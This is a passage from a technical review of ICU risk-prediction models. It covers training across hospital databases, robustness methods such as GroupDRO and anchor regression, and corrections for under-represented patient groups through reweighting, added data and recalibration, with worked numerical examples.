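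They also trained on all four databases at once, including the test database. For sepsis, the gain over training on the test database alone was larger when that database had fewer sepsis cases: 0.055 in Amsterdam (764 cases), 0.016 in HiRID (1,986), 0.015 in MIMIC-IV (3,730) and 0.003 in eICU (5,835).

### Overestimated risks

Pooled models often overestimated risk in the new database, even after the researchers recalibrated them on held-out patients from the training databases. One likely cause is that outcome rates differ between databases. In eICU, 5.5% of eligible stays ended in death, compared with 8.7% in the other three databases combined. A model calibrated to the higher rate will predict too many deaths in eICU unless its inputs explain the whole difference.

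If patients who die look the same in both places, and so do patients who survive, a hospital can correct this with only its own death rate:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of death at the hospital / odds of death in the training data).

The odds of death are 0.058 in eICU and 0.095 in the other three databases, a ratio of 0.61. Multiplying the predicted odds by this ratio lowers a predicted risk of 20% (odds of 0.25) to 13% (odds of 0.153). The correction leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the patients in the same order. It is not enough on its own, though, because Amsterdam has a much higher death rate than the rest, so death rates alone would make a pooled model *underestimate* risk there.

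### The oracle comparison

A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital. A model trained on MIMIC-IV itself scored 0.824. Sepsis is easier to predict in the Boston data, so the eICU model's score rose even though it was 0.055 below that of the locally trained model. Rockenschaub and colleagues call the locally trained model an "oracle" because it learned from data that an imported model lacks.

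The score of a model trained on a hospital's own data is an upper limit on performance there only if the model had enough data. In Amsterdam, the sepsis model trained on all four databases scored 0.808 and the local model scored 0.753, so the local score understated what was achievable.

Their scores are for whole databases and not for patient groups, and two of the four databases do not record race.

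### Methods for learning shared patterns

Ordinary pooled training minimises the average prediction error, so the model can rely on a pattern that works very well in one database and badly in another if this lowers the average. Several algorithms try to prevent this by rewarding patterns that hold in every training database.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) does so by concentrating on the database where the model currently does worst. Each database has a weight in training. After every step the algorithm updates the weights,

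new weight ∝ old weight × exp(*η* × error in that database),

and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose three databases start with a weight of 0.33 each and the model's errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With *η* = 1, the new weights are 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39. The default *η* in the study was 0.01, so a shift of this size would take about 100 steps. If the model had relied on a testing habit from one database, its errors in the others would stay high, their weights would grow, and the habit would become less useful.

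Rockenschaub and colleagues tested GroupDRO and four other algorithms. One penalises differences between databases in the network's internal activity, another in its prediction error, and a third in the gradients used to adjust the network. The fourth holds out some of the training databases at each step to simulate a new hospital.

None of the five algorithms consistently beat ordinary pooled training. GroupDRO was never significantly worse, but it was significantly better in only 2 of 12 comparisons, and at the threshold used (p < 0.1) chance alone would produce about one. The algorithm that penalises unequal prediction errors produced the largest gain, raising AUROC for kidney injury on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754. But for the same outcome it lowered AUROC from 0.804 to 0.656 on eICU and from 0.835 to 0.746 on MIMIC-IV. A team would need to know beforehand which kind of hospital it is dealing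 with to use such an algorithm.

With only three training databases, a pattern found in all of them may still be a coincidence. The database with the highest error is also not always the one that can improve most. Sepsis is hard to predict in eICU even for a model trained on it, perhaps because the sepsis labels there depend on antibiotics alone. GroupDRO would keep giving such a database more weight without reducing its error much.

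### Anchor regression

Londschien and colleagues had more success with anchor regression, which penalises a model when its average error in any one database is far from zero. They explain the reasoning using vasopressors. These drugs raise blood pressure in every hospital, but their link with death depends on which patients doctors give them to. In a unit like Amsterdam's, where most patients receive them, a model that treats vasopressors as a sign of danger will overestimate risk for the unit as a whole, so its average error there will be large.

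For every training database *h* with *n* patients, let *r* be a patient's error (the real value minus the predicted one) and *r̄* the average error in that database. Anchor regression minimises

Σₕ [ Σ *r*² + (*γ* − 1) × *n* × *r̄*² ].

The first term is the ordinary squared error and the second is the penalty. The penalty is zero when *γ* = 1 and grows as *γ* increases. The table compares two invented models on two hospitals with 100 patients each.

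| | Total squared error | Average error, hospital 1 | Average error, hospital 2 | Score with *γ* = 1 | Score with *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 40 | 58 |
| Model B | 46 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 46 | 48 |

Ordinary training selects model A, which has the smaller total error. Training with *γ* = 2 selects model B, which is somewhat less accurate but not systematically wrong in either hospital.

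Londschien and colleagues combined data on about 400,000 patients from nine databases to predict creatinine, lactate, kidney injury and circulatory failure hours ahead. They trained on up to six databases of mostly adult patients and reserved three unusual ones for testing: the Chicago network NWICU, the infection database from Zigong, and PICdb, from a children's hospital in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. They applied the penalty to a linear model and to boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it.

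With boosted trees, the penalty reduced the squared error for creatinine by around 1% in four databases and around 3% in PICdb. For kidney injury, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve by about 1% in some databases and 4% in PICdb. To put these small gains in context, the researchers estimated how many patients from the new hospital a model trained only on its data would need to match the imported model. In the best cases, the penalty roughly doubled that number.

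A hospital may not get the full gain, because it has to choose *γ* without data from the place where it will use the model. Leaving out one training database at a time and keeping the *γ* that worked best usually gave a value between 1 and 4. That was too low for the three most unusual databases, which could have gained the most. The penalty also did not help in every database.

Londschien and colleagues report results by database but not by patient group, and their penalty does not prevent errors from differing between groups. If a model's predictions are 0.3 too high for women and 0.3 too low for men, and a hospital has equal numbers of each, the average error is zero and so is the penalty. They also tried a version that penalised average errors by insurance type, admission type, ward and year. It helped in some databases, but they did not report whether errors became more equal between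 groups such as publicly and privately insured patients.

### Pretrained models

Another approach is to pretrain a large model on pooled records without outcome labels, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled patients. Jagd and colleagues pretrained a model to forecast patients' measurements using MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU. When they fine-tuned such a model on a database left out of pretraining, it outperformed models trained from scratch mainly when the dataset had fewer than 5,000 patients.

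Jang and colleagues pretrained their model, PULSE-ICU, on 57,726 MIMIC-IV stays. They hid 30% of the events and 5% of the values and trained the model to fill them in. After fine-tuning for 18 tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.887 for predicting death in hospital on MIMIC-IV. They then tested it on eICU, HiRID and P12, a dataset from a 2012 competition, and report substantial improvements after little fine-tuning. eICU and HiRID are the more convincing tests, because the P12 patients came from the same Boston hospital as those in MIMIC-IV.

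In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) pretrained a larger model, ICareFM, on a harmonised collection. According to Londschien and colleagues, who share a co-author with that paper, ICareFM without any local training data performed as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients. They also report a "square-root" rule: quadrupling the external data helps about as much as doubling the local data. If the rule holds, a hundredfold increase in external data would help about as much as a tenfold increase in local data.

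The main results for these models are averages over whole databases, so a hospital cannot tell from them whether fine-tuning on a few patients helps its smaller patient groups.

Pretrained models can also have an overlap problem, because their training data may include the test data. Companies and laboratories do not always disclose what data they used to train their general forecasting models. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) compares two such models with models trained on ICU data, and cautions that the two general models may have been trained on the four public databases used in the test. A good score on MIMIC-IV is therefore weak evidence of how well such a model would work at a new hospital. A team can avoid the problem by testing on private records or on a database that became public after the model's training ended.

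### Fixing the direction of drug effects

Drugs are difficult to use as inputs because doctors choose the dose according to how ill the patient is. When blood pressure falls, doctors raise the dose of a vasopressor to bring it back up, so high doses accompany low pressures in the records. A model can learn that the drug lowers blood pressure. Its predictions may be good as long as doctors dose the same way, but they may fail in a unit that starts the drug earlier.

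Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, correct this with pharmacology. Their model, PhysioWorld, predicts a patient's next vital signs under a given course of treatment. They wrote 70 rules covering 28 drugs, each of which states only a direction, for example that noradrenaline raises mean blood pressure. The size of the effect comes from the data. At every step:

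1. The model makes one prediction with the recorded doses and another with the doses set to zero.
2. The difference between the two is the estimated effect of the drugs.
3. If the effect has the wrong sign, the program sets it to zero. If the sign is right, or if the patient is on two drugs that push in opposite directions, the effect stays as it is.

Suppose the model predicts a mean pressure of 62 with noradrenaline and 66 without it. The estimated effect is −4, which contradicts the rule, so the corrected prediction is 66. (The real program makes the correction inside the network, so that it also carries over into later predictions.)

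To test the model, Xu and colleagues divided MIMIC-IV patients with circulatory disease into groups, trained it on one group and tested it on the others. For example, they trained it on the patients with the lowest vasopressor doses and tested it on those with the highest. The table gives the typical error averaged over nine vital signs.

| Method | Similar patients | Other age groups | Other vasopressor doses | Other sedative doses |
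|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 10.57 | 10.86 | 10.83 | 10.91 |
| PatchTST, a general forecasting model | 8.93 | 9.68 | 12.15 | 11.60 |
| Causal Transformer, built to model treatments | 9.08 | 9.72 | 10.45 | 10.28 |
| PhysioWorld's network without the rules | 7.95 | 9.34 | 11.15 | 11.60 |
| Rules applied only to the final prediction | 7.92 | 8.55 | 9.65 | 9.38 |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 8.41 | 9.42 | 9.21 |

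The forecasting model's error rose more with a change in dosing than with a change in age. On patients with other vasopressor doses, the model did worse than repeating the last value. Part of the increase in error from the first column comes from smaller training sets, but the age and dose slices were of similar size, so size does not explain the difference between them.

The benefit came from the pharmacology and not just from having a constraint. When Xu and colleagues reversed all 70 rules, the model did worse than with no rules. When they instead estimated the directions from the patient records, only 48% agreed with pharmacology, no better than chance, and almost all of the benefit disappeared. Hospital records are evidently a poor source for learning the direction of a drug's effect.

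The PhysioWorld study repeated the sedative test on four more cohorts: injured patients from MIMIC-IV, patients with circulatory disease and injured patients from the older CareVue years of MIMIC-III, and surgical patients in Seoul. The same rules worked without changes under both of the Boston hospital's charting systems. But each model was trained and tested within one cohort, so the experiment does not show that a model trained under one system works under the other. On all four cohorts, PhysioWorld's error was 0.06 to 0.09 lower than that of the version that applies the rules to the final prediction, but every 95% interval for the difference included zero. Most of the advantage seems to come from having the rules, and the results on these smaller cohorts do not confirm a further gain from PhysioWorld's more elaborate way of applying them.

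Xu and colleagues do not break down their results by race, and they report the age test only as an average over all pairs of age groups, which could hide a poor result for the oldest patients. They also include no rules for oxygen saturation, the vital sign whose measurement errors are known to differ by race.

### When pooling helps

The number of local patients matters most. As a hospital's own data grew, Londschien and colleagues compared an imported model left unchanged, the same model refitted on local patients, and a model trained only on local patients. They refitted the boosted trees by keeping every split and replacing the value at the end of each branch with a blend of the old value and one estimated from local patients. They also used the local patients to set the proportions of the blend.

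The imported model performed best when there were very few local patients, the refitted model when there were more, and the local model when there were a large number. For five of the six core databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once there were about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. A unit with 500 new patients a year would need at least 20 years to reach that point, so most hospitals would do best to import a pooled model and refit it.

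According to *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, three Dutch hospitals already use a readmission model trained on each hospital's own records, but setting it up at each site is slow and costly.

The benefit of pooled training also depends on the outcome being predicted. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested a model trained on many institutions that predicts whether a hospitalised child will need intensive care. The model did well on other patients from a multi-institution database but much worse at one new hospital, where models built in the same way on local data did very well. This is probably because a child's place of care depends on free beds, staffing and local protocols, and a pooled model learns an average of these that may not match any actual hospital. Death and creatinine mean much the same everywhere, so they suit pooled training better.

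Pooling databases helps much less when a hospital is of a kind that none of them contains. The closest test is the children's hospital in Zhejiang, where typical creatinine is about 0.7 milligrams per decilitre, against 1.1 to 1.3 in the core databases. For predicting creatinine or lactate there, training on all six core databases worked only about as well as training on 100 of the hospital's own patients. Adult hospitals can be unusual too. Salzburg is in a country next to Switzerland, yet its database was the most dissimilar of the six.

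The special algorithms can't close this gap, because they learn what is stable from the differences between the training hospitals. Anchor regression's theoretical guarantee covers only linear models and changes of the same type as those in the training data, though the changes may be larger. Suppose doctors at every training hospital order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient. Patients without a lactate result are then at low risk in all of these hospitals, and an algorithm that keeps shared patterns will keep this one. In a district hospital in Malawi that has no lactate test, a model using this pattern would mark every patient as low risk.

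New databases may narrow the gap. *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings* (2026) accompanied SafeICU, a dataset from the All India Institute of Medical Sciences that credentialed researchers can use under a data agreement. But the institute is a national referral centre, so smaller hospitals remain unrepresented. A team building a model for a smaller hospital would probably learn more from a few hundred local patients than from adding another American or European database to the training data.

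## Correcting errors in under-represented groups

A model that misses more deaths in one group of patients has often been trained on few patients from that group. A team that cannot collect more local records can make the group's existing records count for more in training, add records from other hospitals, or adjust the model's predictions after training.

### Reweighting

Take a cohort of 1,000 patients, 100 of them Black, and a hospital where 30% of ICU patients are Black. Reweighting gives each patient a weight equal to the group's share at the hospital divided by its share in the cohort:

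weight of a Black patient = 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

weight of any other patient = 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78

The weights still add up to 1,000, but an error on a Black patient now adds almost four times as much to the training loss as the same error on anyone else. If 20 of the 100 Black patients and 90 of the 900 others died, the unweighted death rate is 11% and the weighted rate is 13%. The hospital's death rate would also be 13% if each group died there at the same rate as in the cohort.

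The price is precision, because the result now depends heavily on 100 people. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (100 × 3² + 900 × 0.78²) ≈ 690.

An average from the weighted cohort is about as uncertain as one from 690 unweighted patients. If the cohort had only 20 Black patients, each would need a weight of 15, and the effective sample size would fall to 200.

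Reweighting changes how much each recorded patient counts but adds no new data. If none of the 100 Black patients had long-standing kidney failure, the model learns nothing about Black patients with that condition, whatever the weights. Restoring the Hispanic share in the eICU troponin example would give each of the 11 remaining Hispanic patients a weight of about four, so one unusual death among them would count about four times.

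Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong values. If an oximeter reads 93% for a patient whose true saturation is 88%, a weight of 3 triples the influence of the wrong reading. Reweighting can't supply missing test results either, whatever the reason they are missing. If doctors ordered lactates only for the sickest Black patients, tripling the weight of those results makes the whole group look sicker than it is. *Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm* (Kakadiaris, 2024) reports fewer laboratory tests on the first ICU day for Black patients than for other groups. The counts are not adjusted for severity, so they don't prove unequal care.

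### Whether extra influence helps

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) predicted death in hospital from patients' first 48 hours in the ICU, using 21,139 patients from MIMIC-III and 30,680 from eICU. They compared ordinary training with four alternatives: including equal numbers from each group in every training batch, training a separate model for each group, using algorithms like GroupDRO that focus on the group with the worst results, and selecting the trained model that did best for its worst-off group. In both databases, ordinary training did best overall and for every age, sex and racial group.

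The few exceptions came from 212,140 general admissions at Stanford, where balanced batches roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients but did not improve the ranking. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a group may require collecting data on more of its patients, or measuring something that predicts the outcome better. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* credits Chen and colleagues with the same argument, from earlier work on MIMIC-III. The smallest groups had wide margins of error, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

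Balancing groups in the training data may matter only when the model has to treat them differently. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained image and text models on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not the retraining set included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its retraining set included none of them.

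The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each image, helped predict which groups would gain. A group's scarcity and the model's poor starting performance on it did not predict this. If X-rays of old and young patients with fluid around the lungs get similar numbers, what the model learns from the young also applies to the old. Alloula and colleagues did not test tables of ICU measurements, but the idea would explain why balancing did so little in MIMIC-III and eICU.

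Reweighting can also appear to do harm. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues trained a neural network on 17,883 MIMIC-IV stays and tested it on 4,400, of which 494 ended in death. At a cut-off of 0.50, the reweighted version identified only about 15% to 45% of deaths, depending on the ethnic group, while the other versions identified about 70% to 96%. The reweighted version still had good accuracy and AUROC.

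The fixed cut-off probably accounts for much of the difference. Without reweighting, the model's predictions were far too high. It raised false alarms for 23% to 31% of survivors, depending on insurance, so it gave roughly a third of all patients a risk above 50%, when only 11% died. A version with more realistic predictions would flag fewer patients at 0.50, and so catch fewer deaths, even if it ranked patients equally well. Comparing the versions at the same number of flagged patients would show how much of the loss is not due to the cut-off.

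In the same study, the researchers also tried a stricter kind of balancing. They divided patients into 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance, drew equal numbers from each, and retrained only the last part of the network. The smallest combination had nine patients in the test set. If it had four times as many in the training set, the balanced set held about 1,100 of the 17,883 stays. The false alarm rate fell by 5 to 8 percentage points across the insurance groups, and the model still caught about 80% of deaths or more. But it caught 17 of 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare and only 2 of 5 among Black women in the "other" insurance category. Because that group had only five deaths, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 12% to 77%.

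Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, had more success with methods that target errors instead of the number of patients. Correcting across groups defined by combined characteristics reduced calibration errors by a further 5.7% to 11.1%, and false negative rates by a further 4.5%, compared with correcting one characteristic at a time. They used data from two emergency departments to predict hospital admission. Admission is much more common than death, so the methods had more cases to learn from in each group.

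### Copying patients

Over-sampling copies patients instead of weighting them. Including each Black patient three times has much the same effect as a weight of 3 and adds no new information. A variant, SMOTE, creates new patients by interpolating between similar real ones, which can produce impossible values, such as a ventilator status between on and off.

Teams more often copy patients with a rare outcome than patients from a small group, and copying by outcome distorts the predicted risks. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on ten clinical datasets with and without equalising the numbers of patients who did and did not have the outcome. It tested copying patients with the outcome, SMOTE, and discarding patients without the outcome. None systematically improved AUROC, and all three made the predicted risks less accurate.

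One of the ten datasets came from an ICU in Mannheim, Germany, where 4.6% of the records belonged to patients who died within 48 hours. Discarding survivors until the two classes were equal in size lowered the AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.88, but it moved the calibration intercept, the average correction that the predictions need on the log-odds scale, from −0.05 to −3.16. This is close to the value expected in theory, because a model trained on equal classes learns a base rate of 50%, which has log-odds of 0, while the log-odds of the real rate are log(0.046 / 0.954) = −3.03. A patient with an average risk of 4.6% would get a prediction near 50%.

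Simulations in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* gave the same result for logistic regression. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and lowering the cut-off to catch more cases.

### The data addition dilemma

Patients from another hospital add information, but they also bring that hospital's case mix and charting habits. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) measured this tradeoff in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each. They predicted death from the first 24 hours of data, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients per hospital. Adding the patients from hospital 443 to the training data raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

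Shen and colleagues trained a small model to tell the patients of two hospitals apart, so that they could predict which hospitals would help. Its average score is about 0.5 if the hospitals are so similar that it can only guess, and near 1 if they differ a lot. When they trained a model at one hospital and tested it at another, a higher score went with a larger loss of AUROC. The correlation was −0.30, so the score explains about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates were not reliable predictors.

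The score was still of some use. At hospital 199, a model trained on local patients had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The score also needs little data, since a version computed from 50 patients agreed closely with one computed from 2,000.

A large dataset can be worth surprisingly little if its patients are the wrong ones. Shen and colleagues reproduce a formula by Meng for the effective sample size when a dataset is used to estimate an average:

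effective sample size ≤ *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²).

Here *f* is the share of the population that is in the data, and *ρ* is the correlation between being in the data and the value of interest, much like the *ρ* for untested lactates. If a dataset includes 20% of a million patients and *ρ* is only 0.05, the effective size is at most 0.25 / 0.0025 = 100. An estimate from the 200,000 records is then no more accurate than one from 100 patients drawn at random.

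After the three most similar hospitals were added, accuracy in the worst-off racial group rose from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 but fell from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the difference, and the arithmetic supports this. The accuracies at hospital 443 match 7 and 10 correct predictions out of 12, and a test set of 400 from that hospital would include about 13 patients in the "other" racial category.

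### Adding patients to help one group

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, took up the question of groups in the same 12 hospitals. Their experiment had these steps:

1. Train a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and test it on 400 others from there.
2. Add 1,000 patients from one of the other hospitals, train again and record the change in accuracy on the same test patients, overall and by racial group.
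3. As a control, add 1,000 more patients from the first hospital instead.
4. In a separate run, add only the patients of one racial group from the other hospital.

The experiments used logistic regression, boosted trees and a recurrent neural network. Adding data helped some groups and hurt others. At hospital 458, every added hospital raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but accuracy for the "other" category fell almost every time. At hospital 420, overall accuracy improved, but accuracy for Black and "other" patients sometimes dropped considerably, in some cases even when the extra patients came from hospital 420 itself. Adding patients from the same hospital generally helped, but it was usually not the best choice.

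Tan and colleagues tested three rules for choosing in advance which hospital to add: the one where the group has the largest share, the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients from the group are most similar by the score described above. With logistic regression and boosted trees, no rule predicted the change in accuracy for the group. With the neural network, all three did, but only for Black patients. Three rules, three models and three groups make 27 comparisons, so about one significant result would be expected by chance. The three significant results all involve the same group and model, so they may reflect a single chance finding or a single real effect.

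The test could also have missed a real relationship. Tan and colleagues looked for correlations separately at each hospital, with 11 or 12 possible sources. With 11 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant, twice the strength that Shen and colleagues found across all pairs of hospitals. Similarity may therefore still matter, even though the results show that a hospital cannot rely on these rules.

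Many of the groups were also very small. The table uses the hospitals' patient counts to estimate how many Black patients a test set of 400 would include, and assumes that 7% of those Black patients die.

| Hospital | Black patients in the data | Expected in a test set of 400 | Expected deaths | Change in accuracy from one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 1,352 of 2,580 | 210 | 15 | 0.5 points |
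| 458 | 747 of 2,456 | 122 | 9 | 0.8 points |
| 167 | 154 of 2,107 | 29 | 2 | 3 points |
| 199 | 42 of 2,529 | 7 | fewer than 1 | 15 points |
| 338 | 41 of 2,762 | 6 | fewer than 1 | 17 points |

Averaging over five folds reduces the jumps but does not remove them. With the neural network, adding data "greatly" improved accuracy for Black patients at hospitals 199 and 338, the two hospitals where that accuracy is hardest to measure. At hospital 167, the AUROC for Black patients fell whichever hospital's data was added, while the overall AUROC rose. That fall may be based on about two deaths per test set.

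Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in MIMIC-IV, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate hospitals, and again got mixed results. The largest fall in accuracy, 4.2 points, is listed for Black patients in one table and for Asian patients in another. The urgent category had 17 Black and 12 Asian patients, so the figure is weak evidence about either group.

### The gap between flags and deaths

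Tan and colleagues propose a different explanation for the changes in accuracy. They define the *mean discrepancy* as the gap between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. Accuracy cannot exceed one minus this gap. For example, if 10 of 100 patients die and the model flags 25, the gap is 15 percentage points. At least 15 of the flagged patients survived, so accuracy is at most 85%.

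The exact relationship is

accuracy = 1 − gap − 2 × *m*,

where *m* is the smaller of two shares, missed deaths and false alarms, each as a share of all patients. If the model flags 25 patients but misses 4 of the 10 deaths, it has 4 missed deaths and 19 false alarms. Accuracy is 1 − 0.15 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.77.

Groups with a larger gap had lower accuracy in the experiments, and added data that narrowed a group's gap tended to raise its accuracy. Tan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the gap plays a key role, but the gap is part of accuracy by definition, so the two would move together even if the added patients had changed only how many people the model flags. The correlation does suggest that much of the gain and loss in accuracy came from flagging more or fewer patients, which a team can do without new data by moving the cut-off.

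A model can also have no gap between predicted and actual deaths and still be useless. Among 100 patients, a model that flags ten survivors and misses all ten deaths has no gap and is 80% accurate. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, found a milder real case when they retrained a well-known MIMIC-III mortality model on Stanford patients. The model's average predicted risk was closest to the actual death rate for Black patients, but it was much worse at ranking Black patients by risk than patients of any other ethnic group. The Stanford data included only 354 ICU stays by Black patients, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

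Tan and colleagues suggest adding data from whichever hospital narrows the group's gap most. To find that hospital, a team has to train a model with each candidate's data and compare the model's flags with the outcomes of the group's patients at the team's own hospital. With those outcomes, the team can count the missed deaths directly. The published rule calculates the gap on the test patients, and a model chosen on the test set will look better than it is, so the team also has to keep some patients out of this selection.

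### Accuracy when deaths are rare

Tan and colleagues measured success mainly by accuracy, which depends mostly on how survivors are classified when few patients die. In the example with 25 flags, a model that catches all ten deaths has an accuracy of 85%. Replacing it with a model that flags nobody narrows the gap from 15 points to 10 and raises accuracy to 90%, but misses every death.

The model Röösli and colleagues tested was 89.6% accurate on MIMIC-III test patients but caught only 25.5% of the deaths. Because 11.6% of these patients died, flagging nobody would have been 88.4% accurate. At Stanford, the model's accuracy rose to 90.7%, while the share of deaths it caught fell to 18.6%.

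Overall accuracy can hide differences between groups. Kakadiaris reports an accuracy of 82% to 83% for models that predict whether an ICU stay will last four days or more. One of these models found 69% of the long stays among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but only 55% among those on Medicare.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that accuracy is an "improper" measure at any clinically relevant cut-off other than 0.5 or the outcome's overall rate, meaning that wrong probabilities can have a better expected score than the true ones. Suppose a hospital sends help to anyone with a risk above 10%. Among 100 patients whose true risk is 20%, flagging everyone gives 20 correct predictions, and flagging no one gives 80. A model that understates their risk to below 10% therefore has better accuracy than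 one that predicts it correctly.

Tan and colleagues also report AUROC by group in an appendix, but leave many values blank because a group's sample contained no deaths.

### Recalibration

Recalibration changes a finished model's predictions so that they match observed rates. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each prediction with a new value and never reverses the ranking of any two patients. The example uses 200 invented patients held out from training.

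| Original prediction | Patients | Deaths | Observed rate | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 15% | 60 | 9 | 15% | 13% |
| 30% | 40 | 4 | 10% | 13% |

The observed death rate should rise with the prediction, but it falls from 15% to 10% between the last two rows. The method merges these rows and assigns all 100 patients the combined rate of 13%. A few more or fewer deaths would have changed the result considerably.

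Tan and colleagues held out 200 patients for this step, from the same mix of hospitals as the training data. They report the average change in accuracy after adding data from the best, median and worst hospital for each group, with and without recalibration.

| Added hospital | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2% → +3.4% | +6.1% → +8.7% | +2.3% → +2.8% |
| Median | +0.6% → +1.5% | +1.2% → +0.1% | +0.7% → +2.2% |
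| Worst | −4.1% → −5.9% | −3.4% → −13.0% | −3.4% → +1.2% |

They conclude that the combination gives, on average, the highest best-case outcomes and better worst-case ones. The table fully supports this only for White patients, whose results improved in all three rows. Worst-case outcomes were worse for Black patients and much worse for the "other" category, and best-case outcomes for Black patients also fell. Recalibration helped these two groups in two of six comparisons. The margins are wide (±4.4 points on the −13.0%), so the size of the harm is uncertain, but the table shows no worst-case improvement for the groups that needed it.

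The likely reason is that the same curve is applied to all patients. At hospital 199 about 96% of patients are White, and a held-out sample of 200 would include about three Black patients. A curve fitted to that sample corrects the model for White patients. If the model overstates risk in one group and understates it in another, as in the example of ten patients, no single curve can correct both errors.

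Tan and colleagues also conclude that choosing the right hospital matters more than recalibration, based on a comparison of the best hospital without recalibration and the worst hospital with it. That comparison would favour choosing a hospital even if all hospitals were equally useful, because chance alone would make some results better than others. If 12 sources had no real effect and chance moved the measured accuracy by a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the best would show an average gain of about 4.2 points and the worst an equal loss. The results for Black patients without recalibration were +4.2, +0.6 and −4.1. Some hospitals may well be better sources than others, but chance could also explain the differences in this table.

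### Choosing a correction

Moving a cut-off costs much less than finding new patients, so a team can start with the cheap corrections and stop when one works.

1. Count missed deaths and false alarms in the group. If the group had only a handful of deaths, first collect more test patients, since no correction can be judged on five deaths.
2. Check the ranking within the group. If the model ranks its patients well but misses many deaths, the predictions are too low, and a lower cut-off or recalibration on local patients may be enough.
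3. Train on a quarter, half and all of the group's patients to see whether the error is still falling. Shen and colleagues describe a common formula for such curves, error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *c*, where *n* is the number of patients. With *a* = 2, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.30, the error is 0.50 at 100 patients, 0.40 at 400 and 0.35 at 1,600, and no number of patients will bring it below 0.30. Near that floor, the team needs better measurements, such as blood gases to check the oximeter. The formula assumes that new patients resemble the old ones.
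4. Try weights if the hospital's mix of patients differs from the cohort's. Report the effective sample size, and compare the weighted and unweighted models at the same number of flagged patients.
5. Add outside patients if local ones are scarce. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), training on several institutions gave only modest gains over complete local data, and was most useful when local data were limited. The similarity score can shorten the list of candidate hospitals, and a synthetic data generator is another possible source. Choose among the candidates on one set of local patients and measure the result on another, because the winner's score in the first set is partly luck.
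6. Recalibrate last, on local patients, and look at each group separately afterwards. If the group's missed deaths increase, go back to the uncalibrated model or fit a separate curve for the group when it has enough deaths.

If the error for the group is still too high, the hospital can avoid using the model in decisions about those patients while it collects more of their records.

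## Training and checking synthetic patient generators

A team with too few patients from one group, and no suitable hospital to borrow data from, can try to generate artificial patient records. A synthetic data generator is a model trained on real records to produce artificial ones, such as a record of an invented 70-year-old woman with six hours of blood pressures, two blood tests and an outcome. According to a systematic review, *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, researchers use such records to get around privacy rules, restricted access and scarce data. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to share its patients' records may be able to share artificial ones instead. Some teams also add synthetic patients to small groups in the training data, or use synthetic patients to test their models.

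Generators of synthetic ICU patients are usually trained on MIMIC and eICU. Any bias in these databases carries over into the synthetic records, and the generator can add more.

### How the synthetic records go wrong

A generator reproduces the errors in its training data. If the Boston oximeters read too high for Black patients, the synthetic Black patients will also have readings that are too high.

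A generator can also make an imbalance worse. Training minimises the average error over all patients, and a group that makes up 1% of them contributes about 1% of that average. The generator can therefore score well while producing hardly anyone from the group. In *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021) found that Black patients and patients who died were both strongly under-represented in a synthetic copy of a MIMIC-III dataset. HealthGAN, which made the copy, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates patients and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

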